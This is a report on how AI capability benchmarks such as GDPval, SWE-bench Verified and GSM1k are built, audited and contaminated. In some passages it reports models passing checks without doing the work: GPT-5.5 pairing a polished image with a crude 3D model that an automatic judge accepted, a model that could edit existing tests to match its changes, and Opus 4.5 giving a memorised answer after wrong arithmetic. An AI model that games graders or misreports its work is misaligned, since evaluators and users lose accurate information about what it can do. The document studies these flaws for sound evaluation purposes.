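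Even on the tasks that GDPval does cover, someone has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the saving when an expert tries a model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. Let $H$ be the time a person needs for the task, $M$ the model's time, $R$ the time to review its work and $w$ the win rate. The speed-up is

$$\frac{H}{M + R + (1-w)H} = \frac{404}{4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404} \approx 1.12$$

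with times in minutes and figures for GPT-5. The model itself was 90 times as fast as the expert, but the expert saved only about 11% of the time. With a win rate of 74% and the other figures unchanged, the speed-up would be about 1.85. If such tasks filled half of somebody's working week, the whole week's work would take about 77% as long as before.

This estimate assumes that an expert who receives a weak draft starts again, which is pessimistic because the expert could repair it instead. However, the estimate is also optimistic in leaving out the cost of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

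An RLI score comes closer to measuring work done without help, but it isn't the share of freelancers' jobs that AI can take over either. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires a team or contact with the client, and they say that a model scoring 100% might still do worse than people at work they didn't test. The projects an AI completes can also be worth less than average. At launch, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects made up only 1.2% of the total value.

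A model with a low RLI score may still be useful to freelancers. The Center for AI Safety judged that a ring design by Fable 5 was much better than earlier models' attempts but still below professional standard. A jeweller might save hours by starting from such a design, but it would still count as a failure in the automation rate.

Brand and Burnham expect that AI systems with very high scores on these benchmarks would change jobs more than replace them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers have begun to do.

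### The case for testing paid work

Both benchmarks have better construct validity for professional work than an exam does. An exam question has one short answer, while a GDPval task may require a model to read several files, decide what matters and lay out a report that a colleague can use, and graders see all of this. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* adds that even demanding tests of coding and research cover a tiny fraction of the work people do. GDPval can also stay useful longer than an exam, because its designers can replace the human deliverables with stronger ones once models regularly beat them.

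These advantages depend on human graders, who are slow and expensive. OpenAI built an automatic grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. But the grader was based on GPT-5, and it agreed with experts less often on work by strong OpenAI models.

The RLI's automatic judge did worse. The Center for AI Safety tuned it to match human verdicts on four earlier models, then tried it on two new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, and submitted it with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like the picture. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. The automatic judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it may be good enough for comparing them.

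Real tasks can also go out of date. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the public GDPval tasks are set at a time that has now passed. One is to write an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

### Who gains from the results

OpenAI sells models for the kind of work that GDPval tests. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services*, for instance, offers GPT-6 Astra for research, financial modelling and client-ready documents. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* described the launch of GDPval as part of an effort to show that AI is useful at work, after studies found that many companies were getting little from it. High scores help that effort, but OpenAI's own paper ranked a competitor's model first, which makes crude favouritism less likely. The company's choice of which tests to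 report for a new model deserves more suspicion.

The Center for AI Safety campaigns on the risks of AI, including job losses. In *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, it cites the RLI while presenting a tool that estimates lost wages in each American state. Rapidly rising scores help that campaign. Scale AI sells training data, so it has a commercial reason to publicise work that models can't yet do. These interests don't show that the scores are wrong, but 230 of the 240 projects are private, so outsiders can't recheck most of the verdicts.

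A larger study from MIT, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 text tasks. It found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. Because a language model could attempt all of the tasks in text, the study is a better check on GDPval than on the RLI's animations and floor plans.

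## SWE-bench Verified: what an audit of a coding benchmark found

Coding benchmarks seem able to avoid the human graders that GDPval and the RLI need, because a computer can run a program and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that a computer grades this way. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with the researchers who built SWE-bench, an older and larger benchmark, and AI companies came to report scores on it routinely. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores in February 2026, after auditing the tasks that one of its models kept failing.

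### One item, from bug report to verdict

Each item comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. Someone reported a problem (an issue), and someone wrote a fix, which the project's maintainers reviewed and merged into the code. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to fix the problem.

One of these issues concerns Django, which programmers use to build websites, and reports that usernames can end in a line break. Django compares each new username with a pattern. Before the fix, this line appeared in two places:

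```python
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
```

The brackets list the permitted characters, and `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the name. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the very end, so Django accepted "alice" followed by a line break. The original fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the true end, in both places. A model can make the same change or solve the problem another way, such as by adding a separate check for line breaks.

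To succeed, the model then has to pass every test in two hidden sets. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Here at least one of them must try a name that ends in a line break, since that is the only case the two patterns treat differently. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so they fail if the model breaks something else, such as the handling of ordinary names.

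### How 1,699 items became 500

This procedure is fair when the issue makes clear what the code should do. But programmers write tests to check their own fix, and the tests may require details that aren't in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, someone points out that a function ignores a setting called `copy` and asks whether they have missed something. To pass the hidden test, the function has to show a particular warning, word for word. The maintainers settled the wording in a discussion that the model can't see.

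To remove such items, OpenAI had 93 developers who knew Python well review 1,699 items from SWE-bench. Three developers independently rated each item from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed an item if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the items for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. The review removed 68.3% in all, which left about 540 items, and OpenAI chose 500 of these. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

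GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Easier items may explain part of the rise. But scores also rose among items of the same estimated difficulty, so the review probably removed many nearly impossible items.

### The audit of 138 items

In the six months before the audit, the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from faults in the items. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 items that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 items.

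| Fault | Share of the 138 items | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of solving the problem | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

An item from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has the most common fault. The issue asks for a diagram to show certain information about types. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original fix introduced and the issue never mentions. If a model solves the problem without a function of that name, the tests stop with an error before they check anything.

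In an item from SymPy, a mathematics library, the tests cover more than the task described. The original fix resolved three separate issues with one function, but the item describes only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the items OpenAI audited, which it picked from those o3 often failed. Faulty items are more common among failures, as wrong reference answers were in Humanity's Last Exam. If the rate applied to all 500 items, about 297 would be faulty in this way, yet o3 apparently solved 362 consistently, which leaves only 138. Those 362 may have other faults that an audit of failures would not find, particularly tests so lenient that they accept incomplete work.

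The audit does show a minimum number of faulty items:

$$0.594 \times 138 \approx 82 \qquad \frac{82}{500} = 16.4\%$$

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same calculation. The result is well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI's figure was lower partly because maintainers had merged the original fixes. The merges are good evidence that those fixes were sound, but they don't show that the tests would accept a different sound fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives the old estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

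### What the models had already seen

All the issues and fixes are public, and developers train models on code from public projects. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company had judged almost impossible. For one of these items, the tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such an option around version 4.1 or 4.2.

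OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 had memorized about every item. GPT-5 had 15 turns to find a prompt that drew out the memorized material. Because it had access to the reference fix, another model checked that its prompts didn't reveal too much. Given only the identifier of the username item, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the complete fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from an astronomy library's code word for word.

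The example from GPT-5.2 is less impressive than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI reports that the model output the exact fix for an item about logging in to Django. The model did recall the new condition exactly, but put it a few lines too early, before Django has looked for the username under other labels. It remembered something about the item, but its solution would have introduced a new bug that refuses every login in which a site passes the username as, say, "email".

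The examples are good evidence that models from all three developers had seen some of the items. They don't show how many items each model knew, or how often a model uses what it remembers when asked only to fix the bug. Measuring the effect on scores requires other experiments, such as comparing scores on old items with scores on newly written ones.

### Scores above the apparent ceiling

If the tests for the 82 faulty items always rejected correct work, a model that solved every item honestly would score about 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026, close to that ceiling. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported 93.9%. Even if Mythos Preview solved all 418 other items, it must also have passed about 51 of the 82 faulty ones.

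One explanation is that the ceiling is too low. OpenAI described the faulty items as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model might still solve some of them by guessing well. For example, the Pylint tests import `get_annotation` from the same file as the function `get_visibility`, so a model that follows the file's naming style might pick the right name. If correct work passed the faulty tests half the time, the ceiling would be 91.8%. The engineers may also have been too strict about some items.

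Memorisation is another possible explanation for the improvement. Anthropic checked for it by having a Claude model estimate how likely each solution was to be memorised, based on copied code and distinctive comments, and concluded that contamination did not explain the improvement. This method should catch a fix that a model has copied whole, but it is less likely to catch a single remembered function name, which is all a model needs on many of the faulty items.

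Memory alone is unlikely to explain the 13-point rise since Opus 4.6, because both models presumably trained on much of the same public code. A stronger model should also be better at guessing what a maintainer wanted. But nobody can tell from the total score how much of the rise came from skill and how much from memory. Testing Mythos Preview on equally vague items created after its training would help separate the two.

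The uncertainty matters when people convert scores into other measures. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, one reader used the scores to estimate the length of task each model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimates were 6 hours for Opus 4.6 and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. The reader had never published the method because the highest achievable score seemed to be well below 100%, and if that limit was unknown, "the derived time horizons could really be anything".

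### How the scaffold changes a score

Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified with its own scaffold. On 12 February 2026 it upgraded the scaffold, the token limits and the environments in which the code runs, and re-tested important models. The same models scored significantly higher. Epoch AI changed all three at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the scaffold alone. Its default chart now leaves out the older results.

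The scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection from the original benchmark, with an early scaffold that retrieved code for it, and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR.

In Epoch AI's current set-up, the model runs a command or edits a file, gets the result and continues. After every step, it also gets a reminder of its remaining budget. Epoch AI instructs it not to change the existing tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function and update the tests to match. That would be reasonable in a real project, but the code would fail the hidden tests. Epoch AI also cuts off internet access and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human fix, so the model can't look it up.

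Not all testers use all 500 items. Epoch AI leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its computers, while OpenAI used 477 items for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Leaving out 16 items could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and for GPT-5 Mini the difference was 0.1 points. The scaffold and the token budget are much more likely to explain a gap between two companies' scores.

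### SWE-bench Pro and its audits

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the public part, which has 731 items in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. OpenAI's questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. But both benchmarks take their items and tests from the histories of software projects.

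The best score on the public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 potentially broken items. AI agents investigated these by running the code and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken items, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged item, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

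Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate covers the whole benchmark, though the filter may have missed some broken items. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

Some of the faults raise scores, so the ceiling would be above 70%. The agents' review found that 4.1% of all items had tests that check too little as their main fault, and the engineers put this at 9.4%. Without those, 23–25% of the items have faults that could make correct work fail, which would put the ceiling at around 75–77%. The best models have scored above this ceiling too, probably for the same mixture of reasons. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, an independent auditor judged 15–24% of the items in the full set to be unsolvable.

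The company Datacurve had already criticised SWE-bench Pro in May, when it launched a rival benchmark called DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the trials it reviewed. A trial is one attempt by a model, so this doesn't mean a third of the items are broken. Datacurve had an interest in finding fault with a competitor. OpenAI had no such interest in July, because its audit made its own February advice look bad.

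### Working code that maintainers would reject

Even fair tests check only part of what a project needs from a change. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 changes by AI models. The changes covered 95 items from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

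The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below their score on the tests, compared with 34.9 points before it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' solutions passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment.

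The 68% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way because it comes from only 47 fixes, and METR's own error margins don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the gap would still be 16 to 30 points, so fussy maintainers alone don't explain it.

Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, although they had passed the tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 items and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, so their scores were almost equal, but the maintainers saw a clear improvement in code quality.

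The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better prompts or feedback could resolve many of the problems, and it doesn't conclude that the models are unable to write acceptable code. The tasks were also small, and the average human fix changed about 17 lines. An earlier METR comparison used 18 tasks that averaged over 500 lines, but it tested one model and used METR's own staff as reviewers.

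One of METR's results seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, on 27 items, and found only one item where the tests had rejected valid work. This may be partly because the models often made real mistakes, and an unfair test can reject valid work only when a model submits some. The sample is also small enough that the true share of such items could be as high as 19%.

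### FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether a project's maintainers would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Some of the grading criteria are blockers, which a solution must meet to be mergeable. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero, and any other solution's score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

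Several of the grading methods address faults the audits found. When a solution uses different function names from the reference, a language model can adapt the hidden tests to it, so a case like `get_annotation` needn't fail. If the model being tested writes its own tests, a program checks that they fail on the old code. Other checks limit how many files and lines a change may touch, and a language model judges how readable the code is. Language models can make mistakes when adapting tests or judging readability, so people at Cognition reviewed every task by hand.

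In one task, the model has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it wherever the program prints a warning. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, but the solution scores zero. Lu and colleagues explain that the two parts of a warning could end up in different places if someone later changed the function.

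A maintainer may well insist on that, but this blocker resembles the strict tests that OpenAI counted as faults in SWE-bench Verified. It is a fault if the claim is about whether the code works, because it rejects a correct solution, but it may be right if the claim is about whether this project would merge the change.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers than the previous version. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as whether a model that fixes a bug in one place finds the same bug elsewhere. The table compares percentage scores on the two versions.

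| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

The gap between the first and last of these models grew from about 10 points to 28, so the new version separates them much better. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2. At least 49.1% of its solutions must have met all the blockers, and probably more did, because a solution that misses a blocker gets nothing and none gets more than full marks. The score itself isn't the percentage of changes that were fit to merge.

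Cognition keeps the tasks of FrontierCode private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check whether the blockers are reasonable. They could check SWE-bench Pro because Scale AI had published 731 of its items. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page rates that version "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-bench Pro, but that figure comes from Cognition's own analysis.

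## How much seeing the test raises a score: GSM1k and LeakScale

OpenAI's audit found that models from three developers had seen some of SWE-bench Verified's solutions, but it did not measure how much this had raised their scores. Other researchers have tried to measure the effect of leaks, either by writing a new test to compare with the old one or by leaking test items to a model on purpose.

A leak can take several forms. If somebody posts the 500 bookkeeping problems online with their solutions, a model that trains on that page has seen copied items. If an accounting teacher rewrites the problems with new company names, a model that trains on the teacher's version has seen paraphrases, which a search for the original text may miss. A model that can search the web may also find the solutions while it takes the test. Training a model on thousands of other bookkeeping questions in the same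 format is practice, not contamination, because the model sees none of the benchmark's items, but it can still raise the score by more than it improves the model's bookkeeping.

### How a leak changes the average

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60%. If 20% of the items have leaked and the model gets 95% of those right, its score is

$$0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 95 = 67$$

The leak adds 7 points, which is the leaked share times the gain on each leaked item ($0.2 \times 35$). A stronger model gains less from the same leak. If its true accuracy is 90%, the leak adds only 1 point, so the gap between the two models' scores shrinks from 30 points to 24.

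This calculation depends on how accurate the model would have been on the leaked items if they hadn't leaked, which testers normally don't know. They could estimate this from its 60% accuracy on the other items. But the problems that people copy across the web may be easier than the rest, and the model might have got 80% of them right anyway. In that case, the leak would have added only 3 points.

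### GSM1k: a fresh twin for GSM8K

One way to avoid this problem is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. The new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written by people without help from a language model.

The writers saw three GSM8K problems that took a certain number of steps and wrote a new one that took the same number. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the problem if their answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 also passed a final review. Because models do worse with large numbers, Zhang and colleagues then dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

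The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8%. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time scored about the same on both tests. GSM1k has 1,205 items and GSM8K's test set has 1,319, so a model that gets around 80% could score about 3 points differently on the two by chance alone. A consistent drop across a family is therefore better evidence than a small drop in one model.

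Even the models whose scores dropped could do a good deal of school maths. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

### Whether the new problems were harder

A drop doesn't prove that a model had seen the old test, because the new problems might be harder. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, and people picked the odd one out 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. They also gave 14 people 15 minutes on each test, and these people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.

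The timed check is too small to show whether GSM1k is harder. If the two sessions are treated as unrelated, the difference of 0.29 problems has a margin of error of about 0.8 either way, so GSM1k could be somewhat harder or somewhat easier. The models whose scores didn't drop are better evidence that it isn't harder, because harder problems should have lowered their scores too. This group included both weaker and leading models.

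GSM1k may be slightly easier than GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues discarded about a third of the draft problems because two people got different answers, which would remove confusing problems as well as wrong reference answers. Some Claude models also scored a little higher on GSM1k. If it is easier, the measured drops understate how much GSM8K inflated the other models' scores.

### Why a leak is only part of the explanation

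Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to produce the text of GSM8K's test problems. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that gave the test problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, but the relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

Some models did not fit this pattern. The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, but the models' scores hardly dropped on GSM1k. One of the largest drops came from a maths model that gave the test's text a fairly low probability. Its training had used a second model to reward good reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this process leaked information about GSM8K's solutions. Developers can also fit a model to a test without leaking it, by collecting similar training problems or by keeping whichever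 version of the model scores best on the test.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. Its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for just one model, so Zhang and colleagues think Mistral Large had probably seen GSM8K problems too but was good enough to solve new ones. This fits the arithmetic above, where the stronger model gained less from the same leak.

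### LeakScale: each item compared with itself

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids the question of difficulty by giving the same items to a model that has seen the answers and one that hasn't.

A program makes each item. For example, the model may see a description of a Python function that keeps every record whose value is at least a certain number, with four candidates for that number (3, 5, 7 and 9) and a random key. A private register links this key to the correct candidate, say 7. Nothing in the item reveals the link, so a model that hasn't seen the register can only guess and should be right 25% of the time. Half of the 2,048 items are about Python functions and half about SQL database queries.

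Singh ran all four candidates for each function or query on hidden test data before using the item. The correct candidate had to give the right output every time, and each wrong one had to fail on at least a quarter of the data sets. The model only picks a candidate, so its skill at writing code doesn't affect the result.

Singh then trained two adapters for each kind of item. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. Adapter A learned the answers to half of the items and adapter B learned the answers to the other half. Each item therefore has an accuracy with exposure, $Y^{\text{seen}}$, and an accuracy without it, $Y^{\text{unseen}}$. The effect of exposure is the average difference over all $n$ items:

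$$\tau = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( Y_i^{\text{seen}} - Y_i^{\text{unseen}} \right)$$

Both adapters learn the format of the items during training, so the difference between their scores isolates the effect of training on the test's answers. Comparing an adapter with the original model would have mixed that effect with the effect of learning the format.

Singh tested two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and collected 589,824 answers in all. The table shows how many percentage points exposure added to scores. In the last column, the items also had new names for their tables or data fields.

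| Model | Items | Original wording | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Every gain is larger than its margin of error, which is at most 1.5 points. Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, as expected if the register was secret.

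### What LeakScale's numbers measure

The gains are small given that each adapter saw every one of its answers 64 times, in two formats. If a model recalls a share $r$ of the answers and guesses the rest, it gains $75r$ points, so gains of 3.2 to 10.7 points mean that the models recalled only about 4% to 14% of the answers.

This rate is low partly because of the settings. Singh applied the adapters at between 28% and 44% of full strength, and ran Gemma on the SQL items at a setting that makes its answers unusually random. Singh fixed these settings before the main experiment, so they weren't chosen to make the results look better, but other settings would probably have given quite different gains.

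A tester therefore can't subtract 3 to 11 points from a model's MMLU score to correct for leaks. A model can solve many MMLU items it hasn't seen, and the gain also depends on how many items leaked. Singh says the experiment measures one controlled kind of exposure, late in training, not the effect of web text that happens to end up in a model's training data. The experiment also used only one adapter for each half of the items, so the margins of error don't include how much the result would vary if Singh repeated the training.

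Singh emphasises that the gains survived rewording, but this is less surprising given that the reworded items keep the same random keys as the originals. A model that has learned that a key goes with 7 can use that pairing however the rest of the item is phrased. In most real tests, a paraphrase changes or removes such cues.

### Leaking a test during a model's first training

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026) that rewording removed the gain completely. They trained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), from scratch on web text. Into this text they mixed zero to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions.

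With up to 10 copies, the models scored almost as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. But when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, every model scored close to zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised the solutions without learning any maths. This is clearly true of their models, but it was almost inevitable, since models this small can't do competition maths. A much stronger model might learn a method from a leaked solution and use it on a reworded problem, as Zhang and colleagues suspect the strongest models did with GSM8K.

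The figure of 100 copies doesn't apply to large models either. One copy of the test is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the training data for the largest of these models. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, 100 copies would be a far smaller share, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that the share matters. When they trained contaminated models for longer on fresh text, the models became worse at predicting the test's solutions. They cite similar results from Bordt and others for multiple-choice tests.

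Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. Models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test became better at predicting its solutions, but models that had seen more became worse, apparently because they lost some of what they had memorised. If a model's test score falls after fine-tuning, the earlier score may therefore have depended on a leak.

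Randomness also disrupted memorised solutions. Language models usually choose each token with some randomness, and one wrong token can lead a model away from a memorised text. If the risk is 0.5% per token, the model gets through a 100-token solution about 61% of the time, but a 400-token solution only about 13% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the randomness from none to a common setting, scores fell by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models and about 2 in the others. A model that can work out the answer has many acceptable ways to write it down, so randomness should lower its score less.

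### Looking for leaked items

Developers can search their training data for text from a test. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the company removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. For longer items, it split the text into overlapping runs of 20 tokens and dropped any document that shared more than 40% of its runs with a test. It also removed documents with a canary string, a random series of characters that test designers add to their material so that developers can recognise it.

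Anthropic later found that reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers had still got into the training data. On one AIME problem, Opus 4.5's faulty reasoning ended with adding 27,903 and 32,768. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the problem, which it had almost certainly memorised.

Outsiders can't search a company's training data, so they look for indirect signs that a model has seen the test. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried several methods on MMLU. They searched the web for 513 of its questions and found both the answer and much of the wording for 13.8% of them. This method misses paraphrases and pages that the search engine doesn't return. It can also flag questions that no model trained on, because not every page online is in the training data.

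Their second method tests for memorised wording. They hid one wrong answer option, or one word of the question, and asked six models to restore it. On average, the models restored enough of the hidden text to be counted as contaminated on 72.5% of the questions. This is probably much too high, because a model that is good at predicting text can often fill in a missing word in a sentence it has never seen. The models reproduced a hidden wrong option word for word 14.2% of the time, which is harder to do by guessing, unless the option is "none of the above". The method can also miss a model that has memorised the right answer but not the wrong ones.

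In a third test, Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions so that they described key people or things indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. But an indirect description can make a question harder or less clear, so a model might do worse even if it had never seen the original. GPT-4o did better on simple paraphrases than on the original questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the originals, close to chance, which suggests that the software had trouble reading its answers.

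Testing with changed items also misses any leak that still raises scores after the change. On LeakScale, rewording the items made almost no difference to the gain, so a tester looking for a drop in scores would have concluded that the models had not seen the test.

### Detection in reasoning models

Detection is even harder for models that reason at length before they answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, 2025) trained two open models to reason, with and without a leak, and tried ten detection methods on them.

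In the leaked version, the training material included half of the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions by a stronger model. This raised the average score of one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, from 38.4% to 47.2%. The best detection method ranked a leaked question as more likely to have been leaked than an unleaked one 89% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Wang and colleagues then continued with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Although the problems came from outside the benchmarks, the detection methods became less accurate as this training went on. Most of these methods rely on the model being unusually confident on leaked items. Reinforcement learning made the model more confident about everything, so the difference between leaked and other items shrank. Wang and colleagues traced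 this to a common rule in such training that limits how much each update can change the model. Training on the model's own correct answers without the rule didn't hide the leak.

Much of the benefit of the leak remained after both versions of Qwen went through the same reinforcement learning. The leaked version scored 45.5% and the clean version 40.5%. The gap had shrunk from 8.8 points to 5.0, so the model may have lost part of the benefit, but 5 points would still be enough to change its place in many rankings.

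Wang and colleagues also leaked test questions to models that could already reason well, as the last step of training. Scores rose sharply, but almost all the detection methods did little better than chance at identifying the leaked questions. The models had become more confident on similar questions they had never seen, so the leaked ones did not stand out. Failing to detect a leak is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model hasn't seen the test.

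### Practice on the test task

Training on problems from outside the benchmarks also raised Qwen's average score, by 11.3 points, more than the leak added. Some of this gain was a real improvement in reasoning, but some may have come from learning the usual patterns of such problems and how to present the answer.

Removing leaked items doesn't correct for unequal practice, so Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training before comparing them. Suppose one model has practised bookkeeping questions and scores 70%, while another hasn't and scores 65%. After the same training, the first might score 71% and the second 78%. The second model was the better learner, and the original ranking mostly reflected the difference in practice.

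The remedy works only if the extra training is enough for the unpractised model to catch up. Testers also need access to the models' weights or a fine-tuning service, which not every company offers. A firm that plans to use a model as its developer supplies it cares about the original scores of 70% and 65% rather than the scores after extra training, provided that its own work looks like the test.

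### Answers found during the test: BrowseComp

Models that can search the web may find a test's answers even if none were in their training data. *Search time Contamination* describes how people have uploaded the answers to Humanity's Last Exam and other tests to public sites.

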